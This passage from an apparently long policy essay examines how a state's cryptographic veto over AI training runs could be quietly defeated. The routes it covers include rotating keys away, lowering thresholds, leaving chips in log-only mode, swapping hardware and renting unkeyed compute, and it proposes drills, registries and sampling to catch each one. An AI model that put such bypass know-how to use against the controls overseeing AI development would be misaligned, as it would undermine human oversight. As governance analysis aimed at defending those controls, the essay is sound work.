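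Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the processor by comparing its published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also describe a hardware counterpart to Wheeler's second compiler, in which processors from three manufacturers run the same program and any two that agree determine the result. For D, this vote is another threshold, because two processors with the same hidden flaw could approve a run that the third refused. If D trusts only one of the three manufacturers, it should ask that any one refusal be enough to stop a run, though a single faulty or sabotaged processor could then keep a chip idle.

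## Watching for the retirement of a member's key

When state E refused version 8 of the firmware, the other four states had to do without a correction they wanted. After a few such disputes, they might prefer an authority in which E's signature no longer counts. They would not have to expel E or accuse it of anything, because every system that relies on keys has to replace them now and then, and the same routine can remove a member's key.

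Key rotation, the planned replacement of old keys with new ones, can have ordinary causes. A key may leak, an official with access to it may leave, or the device that stores it may wear out. Some organisations also replace keys that have nothing wrong with them. According to *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) aims to replace the key at the top of the internet's naming system about every three years, so that procedures and software stay able to adopt a new one. A notice of key rotation is therefore no cause for alarm in itself, but E has to check everything else the notice changes.

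### Six ways to retire a key

Each change in this table could end E's veto without anyone touching E's private key.

| Change | What E would still see | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new key list omits E's key | Requests keep arriving, and E's device keeps producing valid signatures | The list stored on the chips |
| The number of required signatures falls from five to four | E's key is on the list, and the chips accept its signature | The number stored with the list |
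| E's key passes its expiry date | E's key is on the list, and the log of changes is empty | The date, and the rule for expired keys |
| The authority splits a decryption key again and gives E no share | E still has its old share | The record of when the authority split the key, and for whom |
| The authority reclassifies an action so that it needs no signature | The key, the list and the number five are all as agreed, but fewer requests arrive | A record of every run, including those that needed no signature |
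| The chips log a refusal and start the run anyway | The log shows E's refusal | Machines at work after a refusal |

E can test its key at any time by signing a file and verifying the signature with its public key. This test does not involve the chips, so it will succeed in all six cases. The key can still produce valid signatures years after the last machine has stopped checking for them.

The expiry date is the easiest of these to miss, because a key can expire without anyone acting. Suppose every key on the list lapses after three years unless its owner renews it, and E's key lapses because the renewal form went to an official who had left its foreign ministry. If the chips require five signatures, they will now refuse every run, and everyone will notice. If they require a signature from "every current key", four signatures will now be enough. E should find out whether the list states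 a fixed number of signatures or requires one from every current key.

Reissued shares are harder to recognise. In the earlier two-of-three example, the secret was 7 and the shares were 11, 15 and 19. Someone who knows the secret can split it again with a slope of 2, which gives 9, 11 and 13, and hand the third share to a new holder. The old third holder still has 19, but combining it with the new first share gives 4 instead of 7. To do this without E, the staff need the rebuilt key, which they may have kept from an earlier decryption.

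Reclassification works through the definition of which runs need signatures. If only runs above a certain amount of computation need them, someone could avoid the requirement by raising the limit, dividing one run into ten, or describing a run as a test.

The last change in the table has a legitimate use. Before administrators enforce a new security rule, they often run it in a mode that only logs what it would block. SELinux, a security system for Linux, has a "permissive" mode for this purpose. If someone leaves the authority's chips in such a mode, they will log E's refusals without enforcing them, and E may take the log as proof that its veto works.

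Requiring five signatures on firmware would stop some of these changes, but not those that someone can make by editing a settings file or by waiting.

### Who must sign a new key list

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a published design for secure software updates that its developers began in 2009. It has a strict rule for replacing the root keys, which determine what every other key may do. A device that holds version N of the root key list accepts version N+1 only if enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys have signed it:

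accept = (valid signatures by keys on list N ≥ m_N) and (valid signatures by keys on list N+1 ≥ m_N+1)

Here m_N is the threshold on the old list and m_N+1 is the threshold on the new one. If m_N is two and m_N+1 is three, the new list needs signatures from at least two keys on the old list and three on the new one. A key on both lists counts towards both thresholds. The version number must also rise by exactly one, so a device that has spent a year in storage must check each list it missed against the one before.

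The first condition keeps outsiders from installing a list of their own. The second presumably ensures that the new holders can use their keys before the old keys are retired. The second condition doesn't protect E, because E is not on the new list.

In the example authority, the current list's threshold determines whether the other members can remove E's key without E's consent. If the current list requires five of five signatures, E must sign any new list that omits its key or lowers the threshold to four. If the current list requires four of five, A, B, C and D can sign a new list that contains only their own keys. Their four signatures meet both conditions, and E may not learn of the change until afterwards.

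TUF lets each type of signer have its own threshold. A treaty might do the same, requiring five signatures for a training run but four for a new key list. The other four members could then end E's veto over training by signing a key list that leaves E out. D would take a risk by helping them, because if the new list can be changed with three of the four remaining signatures, A, B and C could remove D next.

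Rotation creates another risk during the changeover. Suppose E replaces its key, and both the old and new keys stay on the list for a month to give every chip time to update. TUF counts each key only once, but it would count E's two keys separately. E could then sign twice and, with A, B and C, reach five signatures without D. To prevent this, the list should record which state owns each key, and the chips should count states rather than keys.

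Whoever delivers updates can also withhold a new list of keys, which TUF's specification calls a freeze attack. If E has replaced a stolen key, chips that never receive the new list will still accept the thief's signatures. TUF limits this by putting an expiry date on the list.

### One lost key

Requiring all five keys protects E from removal, but it also allows a single accident to stop the authority. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the academic society for cryptographers, had such an accident in 2025.

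The association held a vote from 13 October to 14 November to elect three directors and four officers, using Helios, a system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes or decide the outcome. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that two trustees supplied their parts. The third had lost his private key. In a statement, the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" that made the result impossible to obtain. Gutmann (2025) copied the statement to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*.

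The association ran the election again. According to heise online's *WTF*, the trustee, Moti Yung, resigned from that role, and the association introduced a written procedure for handling keys and lowered the threshold to two of three. Two trustees could now collude, a possibility raised by a reader of Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Another reader proposed three of five, which would tolerate two lost keys and still stop two trustees from colluding. That would be a better design for an election but no use to E, because no trustee would have a veto.

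If any *m* of *n* keyholders can authorize an action, the system still works when *n* − *m* keys are lost. It also works when *n* − *m* members refuse to sign, because a chip cannot distinguish a lost key from a withheld signature. Any rule that lets the authority keep operating after keys are lost therefore also lets it operate without the consent of members who refuse.

The association's members could vote again. The example authority would be in more trouble, since a run, a firmware update and a new key list all need five signatures, including one that nobody can produce any more. If the missing item were a share of the key to a model's weights, the states would have to train the model again. Nor is such an accident far-fetched. Suppose each state has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its key. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

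1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The other states will reasonably insist on a recovery procedure, and E should care a great deal which one they choose.

Under the simplest procedure, four states can declare that the fifth, E, has lost its key and replace it, which is the route to removal listed in the earlier inventory. A waiting period would make this harder. The chips could hold the replacement for 90 days and cancel it if they receive an objection signed with the supposedly lost key, which would show that someone still has it. But operators who want to remove E could withhold the objection from the chips, and a thief who has stolen the key could use it to block its replacement.

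Under another procedure, E deposits shares of its private key with the other four members. This is worse than removal because the four could rebuild the key and sign in E's name, and the records would show E's consent to runs it did not know about.

E's best choice is to arrange its own recovery. It could list two keys, kept in different cities, and either one would count as E's single signature. If every state did this and replaced any lost key within the year, and if the losses were independent, the ten-year risk would fall from 39 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The drawback is that a thief would have two places to try. All five states' signatures would still be required, and the other states would have less reason to ask for a recovery procedure that they control.

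### How the internet replaced its root key

The best public example of a key's retirement is in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The top level of DNS, the root zone, has carried digital signatures since 2010. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can store the public half of the root key and check signatures against it, much as the authority's chips store a key list. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through IANA, and the company Verisign maintains the root zone.

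The private half of the root key sits in security devices at two guarded sites in the United States. About four times a year, staff hold a ceremony to sign the working keys for a three-month period with the root key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a volunteer who attends these ceremonies, explains that the devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them.

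ICANN gives outsiders a part in this. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) counts 21 community representatives. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each site, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of the seven to activate a device. The officers may not be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign. The other seven representatives are recovery key share holders. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, an officer keeps the key to an on-site deposit box containing a smart card for the device, while a recovery holder keeps a card that helps decrypt a backup after a catastrophe.

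IANA first planned to replace the root key in October 2017. Some resolvers sent confusing signals about which keys they held, so the organisers waited a year to investigate (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). They replaced the key on 11 October 2018.

In April 2023, IANA generated a key for the second replacement, but then abandoned it because the key would have stayed in use after the maker stopped supporting the security devices. IANA moved to another vendor's devices and generated a new key a year later. The 2023 key never signed anything, but IANA still lists it publicly as "Abandoned".

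| Date | What IANA did or plans to do | Effect on resolvers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Generated the new key at a ceremony | None |
| 11 January 2025 | Published its public half in the root zone | Resolvers that update automatically began a 30-day wait |
| 10 February 2025 | Nothing further | Those resolvers began to trust the new key as well as the old |
| 11 October 2026 | Began signing with the new key | Resolvers without the new key could no longer check the root zone |
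| 11 January 2027 | Revoke the old key | Resolvers that update automatically will stop trusting it |
| 22 March 2027 | Remove the old key from the root zone | None |
| 29 April 2027 | Delete the private half | None |

The 30-day wait protects against someone who has stolen the old key. The thief could use the key to publish a false successor, but resolvers would not accept the successor until they had detected it for 30 days, giving the real owner time to notice and react.

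The October change happened on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, gives the time as 14:00 UTC on 11 October and reports that ICANN announced four days later that the switch was complete. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. The old key no longer signs the root zone, but resolvers will trust it until it is revoked in January, so a stolen copy would still be dangerous. If E is told that a key has been "retired", it should ask which of these stages the authority means.

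The key holders could not have prevented much of this. Any three of a site's seven key holders can activate a device, so it would take five refusals to block a ceremony at one site and ten to block both. They also had no way to refuse only the new key, because a boycott would have stopped the working keys from being signed and eventually disrupted the internet for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. The cards stay in ICANN's buildings, and when the pandemic disrupted travel, the organisers held ceremonies with the key holders attending remotely. ICANN also appoints the key holders, and NicNames' *Strengthening root DNSSEC ICANN appoints eight new trusted community representatives* (2025) reports eight new ones on a single day.

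The holders did not set the dates either. ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018) records that ICANN's board approved the new date for the first replacement. Resolver operators had more influence because, as BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test* points out, they control which keys their own machines trust. Data from their machines delayed the change in 2017. An early plan, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have given several organisations shares of the root key itself, and so a real power to refuse.

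The officers can still watch. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks them to witness each ceremony and report to the wider community on how it went. If staff generated a key that was not on the agenda, several independent people would be there to see it. That is valuable, but a state that accepted a role like this in an AI authority would only be an observer, even though it held a deposit box.

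### Published lists and signed notices

E can still ask for the same openness. IANA's records are useful partly because they overlap, so a change that appeared in only one of them would prompt questions. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that the officer in the first position at the eastern site served from 2010 to 2024, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists his replacement on the October 2024 agenda. *Root KSK Ceremonies* also shows that staff replaced two recovery holders and reissued the recovery cards in April 2024.

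The authority should publish every version of its key list, including the threshold, the expiry dates, the owner of each key and the definition of a large run. Once a month, E's engineers can compare the published version with the one the chips report through attestation. They should read all of it, because five of the six changes leave E's key on the list.

The authority should also send each state a signed, numbered notice of every change before it takes effect. If notice 41 follows notice 39, E knows that one is missing. But E can't tell from the numbers that the latest notice failed to arrive, so the authority should send one every month even when nothing has changed. Similarly, in TUF, an automated process keeps signing a fresh statement of the latest version, so a device can detect a problem when these statements stop arriving.

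### Unannounced drills

E has to refuse a request to find out whether the chips work as the lists and notices describe. A state that has approved every request for six years has never seen its veto work, and a drill lets it test the veto before a refusal matters.

1. With each reply to a request, E sends the other states the hash of a sealed note. Most of the notes contain "no drill" and a long random number. Nobody can read a note from its hash, but E can open it later to prove that a refusal was only a test.
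2. For one genuine request, chosen at random, the note announces a drill and E withholds its signature.
3. E's inspectors pick machines at random and watch the operators load the request with the other four signatures.
4. The inspectors check the machines' electricity use with their own meters. A busy AI chip draws several hundred watts and an idle one far less.
5. A day later E signs, and the same machines should start.

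The third step is easy to leave out because operators normally wait until they have all five signatures. If E merely stays silent, the machines will be idle because the staff followed procedure, so the drill has to submit an incomplete request to the checking code. The last step is a control. If the machines don't start even with E's signature, something else was keeping them idle, and the earlier refusal isn't evidence that the code requires E's key.

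Inspectors can vary the request, for example by adding a second copy of A's signature to the four, or a signature from E's previous key. The chips should refuse both versions.

A full-scale drill is expensive. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, holding up 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million. The other states may also suspect E of using drills to slow them down. Holding up thirty randomly chosen chips for a day would cost only $1,440, so E could test a sample every month and the whole system once a year. The request sent to the sample must declare a full-sized run, because a small run needs no signatures.

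If machines start without E's signature, E has no working veto, whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. A drill in which the machines refuse to start is weaker evidence, because it shows only that those machines refused that request on that day, and someone could change their settings the next morning. Software can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Firmware could similarly enforce the veto except when a request contained a particular serial number, and probably only reading the code would reveal the exception.

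Drills also work badly for key shares. If the other four states have secretly obtained a complete key, they can pretend to be unable to decrypt the file while E's inspectors are watching. Drills don't detect reclassification either, because E receives no request that it could refuse. E can test only the chips it knows about, which may not include those the authority has bought since the last inspection.

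## Controlling the replacement of hardware

Suppose a machine correctly blocks a run during a drill on Monday. Its AI chip fails on Tuesday, and a technician installs a spare. Nobody has signed new firmware or edited a key list, but the drill result is now out of date, because the spare may contain different firmware, a different key list or no checking code.

Such repairs would be frequent. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, the example authority's 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Not every fault requires a new part, but technicians would probably have good reason to open machines every day. State D therefore cannot simply demand that nobody replace anything.

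### Three occasions for an exchange

A repair can undo a security fix. A spare shipped before version 8 came out has never recorded that version number, so its rollback protection will let it accept version 7 if version 7 has not expired. If version 8 corrected a flaw that let operators skip D's signature, technicians who fit old spares could bring the flaw back using only firmware that D once signed.

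The checking code may also run on a separate part, such as a plug-in module. If technicians replace the module, the AI chips keep their serial numbers, and an inspector who counts only the chips will find none missing. Technicians also have ordinary reasons to replace such parts, which wear out or lose their maker's support. Loss of support is why IANA abandoned the root key it generated in 2023.

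New chips replace all the old ones within a few years. If the key list goes into the chips at the factory, whoever prepares the order decides whose signatures the new chips will require. D's key could be missing even though no one removed it. Putting different lists on different chips can also be good practice. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends separate authorisation keys for separate batches, so that a thief who steals one key cannot unlock every chip. D would then have to check every batch for its key.

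The new chips may also lack a check for the veto keys. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding one to all the leading designs would take one to four years. If the check isn't ready when the faster chips are, the authority's staff will want to install them without it.

### Where the check can sit

| Place of the check | Adding it to existing machines | Swapping it out | Whom D must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
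| Removable management module | Technicians plug it in | Technicians unplug it | The site's technicians and the module's supplier |
| Network card | Technicians replace the existing card, and engineers adapt the network | Technicians fit ordinary cards throughout the cluster | The technicians, the card's maker and the network's administrators |
| Separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Possible, if the enclosure allows for cooling and repairs | Someone must defeat the enclosure or use a chip that was never sealed | The enclosure's designers and whoever seals it |
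| Circuits spread through the chip | Impossible | Someone must defeat thousands of circuits or replace the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer |

Many servers have a management module that monitors the machine and handles some of its security. One standard version plugs into a slot, so operators can replace it without replacing the main circuit board. Petrie and Aarne consider the module a relatively simple place to put a check, because the chips' performance depends little on it. But the data for a training run do not pass through the module, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

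Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outside developers to modify. Modern cards have their own processors and encryption hardware, and a run that spans many racks has to send data through them. The cards could encrypt this traffic so that a machine with an ordinary card could not join in. A bypass would then need ordinary cards in every machine that took part, which is possible. Amazon is fitting its own cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Petrie and Aarne cite this as evidence that a third party could install a card with a check, but it is equally good evidence that an operator could replace one. Chips within such a rack also have separate links to each other, so data from a computation that stayed inside one rack would not pass through the cards.

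A sealed enclosure makes removal harder. It could contain capacitors that destroy the chip if someone breaks in, and developers could add these without changing the chip's design. Repairs are the difficulty, because for security nobody should open the enclosure again. Suppose each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year. In a sealed rack of 72 chips, the chance of at least one failure is

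1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 0.975

Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more chips than the work requires, so that the rack can tolerate some failures. Sealing each chip separately would avoid the problem, but designers would need more time to fit the enclosure to each type of chip, and inspectors would have far more seals to examine.

Petrie's embedded off-switches are thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread through the AI chip. Each block controls an essential part of the chip, such as some of its addition logic or a switch that routes data. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero operations. To raise it, the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for a random number the block has generated. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the part it controls. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy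 about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without licences, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

The public keys are part of the circuit, so no firmware update can change them. This also rules out key rotation, so any spare key for D would have to be in the design from the start. Petrie suggests that several parties should have to cooperate to use the signing keys, but leaves licences for particular workloads to future work. Without such licences, D's refusal could block a training run only by stopping everything else the chips do, so D might hesitate to refuse.

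*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares these blocks with a sealed processor. The blocks are redundant, but no single tamper-proof boundary encloses them. The sealed processor is easier to protect physically, but an attacker has only one component to defeat. Ansari judges that both designs still need research and development, and rates control of training runs by several parties' signatures as speculative because no prototype exists.

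Checks that are easy to retrofit are also easy to remove. If developers can add a part to a finished chip, the chip will usually still work after the part is taken out. An enclosure that destroys its contents when tampered with makes removal harder, but only for chips already sealed inside one. The checks available to D soonest are therefore the easiest to remove, and D may have to accept a removable check at first and pay for more inspections. Putting the check inside the chip reduces the risk to D from technicians but increases the risk from the factory.

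### Overseeing production

Aarne and Petrie would place security cameras and observers in each factory, for example one observer from each major bloc at any given time. The international body could lock some of the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design, so that nobody could produce a different one without authorisation from the body's representative. Someone other than the maker would test every checking processor, and a random draw would decide which laboratory received which chips. Devices would also be assigned to customers at random, so a buyer who had arranged for an altered batch could not count on getting it.

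The example authority is a single customer, so the draw should be among its sites and should include the spares. If the authority orders spares separately, two years later and from another production line, anyone who wants to put altered chips into its data centres can concentrate on that smaller order.

If states cannot agree on one maker for the checking processor, two rival blocs could each design and manufacture one. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A processor that one bloc had altered could not permit a run on its own. To get around D, someone would have to compromise both processors or the mechanism that compares them. That mechanism needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps several nested enclosures from different blocs. Aarne and Petrie hope that security would cost little compared with the AI chip, so raising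 its share of the cost from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would be tolerable.

A state outside both blocs can rely on this design as long as it trusts them not to collude. If D is such a state, it should be cautious, because two great powers that both want a run D opposes share a reason to leave D's key out. Each bloc would also control the supply of spares for its own processor, and could slowly shut the system down by withholding them.

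### What a sample can find

Aarne and Petrie would also take a small random sample of finished devices, such as one in 1,000, for thorough examination. Inspectors would check how each device behaves and whether it disables itself when someone tampers with it, and they would compare detailed images of at least some chips with the agreed design. If someone has altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

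1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 altered devices, this is about 63 per cent. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report describes this formula as the probability of picking none. That probability is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37 per cent.)

Inspectors may pick an altered device and still miss the alteration. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that even detailed imaging, which usually destroys the chip, can miss one. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) searched chips for deliberate changes. Electronics For You reports that they found every change in the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre chips but had difficulty at 28 nanometres. Leading AI chips use much finer processes. A separate checking processor doesn't have to be as fast, so its makers could use an older process, which would make it easier to inspect. Checking circuits spread through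 the AI chip would be the hardest to remove, but probably also the hardest to inspect.

Let *q* be the chance that an examination reveals the alteration in a device that has one. If each examination succeeds or fails independently, the chance of discovery is

1 − (1 − 0.001*q*)ⁿ

But the failures may have a common cause. If a method cannot detect a certain kind of alteration, examining more devices with it will not help. In that case, *q* is the chance that the method can detect that kind of alteration at all, and the chance of discovery is *q* times the chance of picking at least one altered device. The table gives the chance of discovery in both cases for *q* = 1/2.

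| Altered devices | Chance of picking at least one | Chance of discovery, independent examinations | Chance of discovery, common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 49.7% |

If 5,000 devices were altered, the inspectors would almost certainly examine at least one of them, but if they used a single unsuitable method, they might have no more than a 50% chance of detecting the alteration. D should therefore ask for inspections by several laboratories that use different methods.

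Sampling gives D reasonable protection against alterations meant to enable a large secret run, because such a run needs thousands of chips. But it gives almost no protection to a state that holds a share of the key to a model's weights. As Aarne and Petrie point out, one compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and a sample of one in 1,000 has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including that device.

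The same inspection rate is too low for spares. Even if every unit in a delivery of 200 were altered, there would be an 82 per cent chance that the inspectors examined none of them. They should examine a few units from every delivery, whatever its size. If half the units were altered, a random sample of five would include at least one altered unit about 97 per cent of the time.

### Records for each replacement

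Ansari likens a chip registry to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. Each chip has a unique identifier, and the registry follows it from the factory to its destruction. D can then check a simple sum:

units delivered = units in service + units in store + units destroyed

If the authority has received 103,000 chips and has 100,000 in service and 1,800 in storage, D should see proof that the other 1,200 were destroyed. If there is proof for only 900, D should ask where the remaining 300 are. This check works only if the records are accurate, so inspectors should verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout the chips' lives, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

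Old checking modules need the same accounting as old chips. A removed module still has its identity key and could answer D's attestation challenges as if it were still in the machine. D should delete that key from its list on the day of the replacement and see the module destroyed. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for this.

D should ask for four records of each replacement.

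| Record | What D checks | What a discrepancy could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the old and new units | The maker's delivery list and the registry | The spare came from outside the supervised supply |
| Certificate of destruction | The old unit's serial number and the signatures of witnesses from more than one state | Someone has kept the old unit |
| Witnessed loading of keys | The key list, threshold and firmware version in the new unit | The unit obeys different rules |
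| Test refusal before service | The unit's response to a request without D's signature | The check does not work or is not connected |

The test is a drill on the new unit, first without D's signature and then with it. If technicians have replaced only the checking module, the test has to include the AI chips that the module controls, because those chips must stay idle without D's signature.

D's officials could not attend dozens of repairs a day, but they could test spares in batches, load the keys and lock the units in a sealed store. Technicians could then fit any of these units without waiting for an official. If the keys are part of the chip's circuits, D has to check the design before production and samples from each batch afterwards, because there is no loading to witness.

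D should complete these tests on a new generation of chips while the old chips are still in service. Once the authority has scrapped the old ones, D can insist on its key only by keeping the new ones idle, and the other states will blame D for the delay.

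## Detecting a parallel system outside the veto

These tests apply only to chips that the authority has registered. Suppose 100,000 registered chips pass every test, so they run the agreed firmware, hold the right key list and stay idle whenever state D refuses. The authority could still rent another 100,000 chips from a cloud company and train its next model on those. D's key would still produce valid signatures and its refusals would still stop the registered chips, but the authority would not need those chips for the run that D wanted to block.

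The rented chips are a parallel system, meaning computing capacity that does the same work outside the keyed hardware. They add whoever can sign the rental contract to D's list of sufficient groups, without the need for a firmware signer, chip maker or technician.

### Who could build one, and from what

What D can find out depends largely on who builds the second system.

| Builder | Convenient starting point | What D could ask to see |
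|---|---|---|
| The authority's own staff | Capacity rented for tests or overflow work | The authority's accounts and contracts |
| The host state | Older chips in government data centres | Little, unless the agreement covers government sites |
| A contractor | Chips it runs for other customers, or weights it has lawfully decrypted | Whatever its contract lets the members audit |
| The other four members | New chips without checking code | Perhaps only what they announce |

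The simplest way for a state to start a parallel system is to make new chips without checking code, if it has the capacity. Aarne and Petrie concede that no mechanism would stop a country with its own chip industry from producing chips without the guarantee processor. Few countries could do this alone. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But if those firms sell both keyed and unkeyed chips, anyone building a parallel system could just order the unkeyed ones.

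Every chip made before the agreement lacks the check. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of these chips from chip makers' records, then recalling and retrofitting some of them. They expect good coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the stock. But they admit that nobody could prove that no secret government data centres exist, since a government might make companies falsify their records. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, points out that old chips break down and become obsolete. That helps D only if the builder cannot buy new ones.

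Renting computing power leaves the fewest traces. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, and that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The site has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No chip had to move or change owner, so the deal would not have changed a registry of owners and addresses.

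A parallel system is hardest to detect when its builder starts with a copy of a finished model's weights, because the builder can then skip training.

### An open precedent in trade law

States can build a parallel system in public, as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) did after a single member blocked the original.

The WTO's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes, with three judges on each case. Appointing a judge requires consensus, so any WTO member can block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every one, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers. By December 2019 only one judge was left and the body could not hear an appeal. In April 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They relied on an existing article in the WTO's dispute rules that lets members agree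 to settle a dispute by arbitration. Arbitrators issued the first award under the arrangement in December 2022, in a dispute between the European Union and Colombia over duties on frozen fries.

The United States' veto over appointments worked throughout, and the WTO's Appellate Body stayed empty, but the other members moved their own appeals elsewhere using a clause that wasn't written for that purpose. States A, B, C and E could do something similar if the authority's founding agreement allowed "voluntary joint projects" among members, so D should check the agreement for such a clause.

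The two cases differ in several ways, most of which make D's position worse. The trade arrangement binds only the members that joined it, so the United States faces no rulings from it, but D would be affected by an AI system that the other four had trained even if it took no part. The trade arrangement also had to be public, because a secret award would have been worthless to the winner, whereas four states might gain from hiding a training run. D's one advantage is that the other four would need time and money to assemble the chips and electricity for a large training run, while arbitrators need little more than a meeting room.

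### A shrinking share of the world's computing

Even if no one tries to avoid D, its veto can lose importance because the rest of the world is buying chips. Let K be the capacity of the keyed hardware and T the total capacity that could do the same work.

keyed share = K / T

If K stays fixed and T grows by a factor *g* each year, the share after *t* years is its starting value multiplied by g⁻ᵗ. If all capacity is keyed at the start, the share is simply

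keyed share after t years = g⁻ᵗ

A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, summarised by Epoch AI, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. With *g* at 2.5, the keyed share falls to 40 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6.4 per cent after three. These figures are only illustrative, because no authority would begin with every chip in the world keyed, and the 2.5 describes the largest machines, which may grow at a different rate from the total.

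For the total, Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, this measure compares each chip's peak speed with that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI chips*, in a November 2026 update, gives growth of 2.6 times in a year. If that rate held for all of 2026, the total sold would be about 52 million by the end of the year. (Epoch AI also publishes a figure of 2.5 a year since 2024, but that one measures the capacity added each quarter.)

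If the example authority's 100,000 chips were H100s, they would have made up about 0.6 per cent of the capacity operating at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for other work, such as choosing advertisements, and was spread among many owners. D should therefore also compare the authority with the largest single site. In September 2024 the largest was a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, an authority that opened with as much capacity as the largest site would have less than a tenth of the largest site's capacity two years later.

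To keep its share when *g* is 2.5, the authority would have to expand from 100,000 chips to 250,000 after one year and 625,000 after two. If D votes against this expansion because it wants AI development to slow down, the share of development that needs D's signature will shrink.

### Fewer chips for the same result

Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, work that needed 100,000 chips will need about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two.

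Estimates of the rate vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months (plausibly five to fourteen). This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about four a year. Both estimates predate the latest models, so the current rate could be outside them.

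| Years from now | Chips needed at 1.8 times a year | At 3 times | At 5.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 55,000 | 33,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 17,000 | 3,700 | 700 |

These figures are for a fixed run length and chip type. A builder could use a tenth of the chips by running them for ten times as long, and newer chips would reduce the number further.

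Aarne and Petrie are less worried by this trend. Better methods usually help the largest developers too, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and could use its stronger models to defend against weaker ones. They think governing the moving frontier is probably enough. D can accept that argument if it joined to have a say over the most advanced models. But the argument offers little reassurance if D wanted to prevent a particular capability, such as help with designing weapons, because that capability costs less to develop each year wherever the frontier is.

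### Cheaper software, but not cheaper chips

A parallel system also needs software. The authority's training programs would be written for its own keyed chips, and moving them to another manufacturer's chips would once have taken a large team months. D might have hoped to hear about the project during those months.

Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, published an account in July 2026 of using AI agents to translate 535,496 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. The figures are his own, and Anthropic, which sells such agents, had bought Bun the previous December. Translation is also easier than most redesign, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can run the old tests on the new one. Training software would need further work to run fast on thousands of unfamiliar chips, and engineers can only do that work on the machines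 themselves. Still, if Sumner's account is even roughly right, D should not count on a rewrite taking long enough to give it warning.

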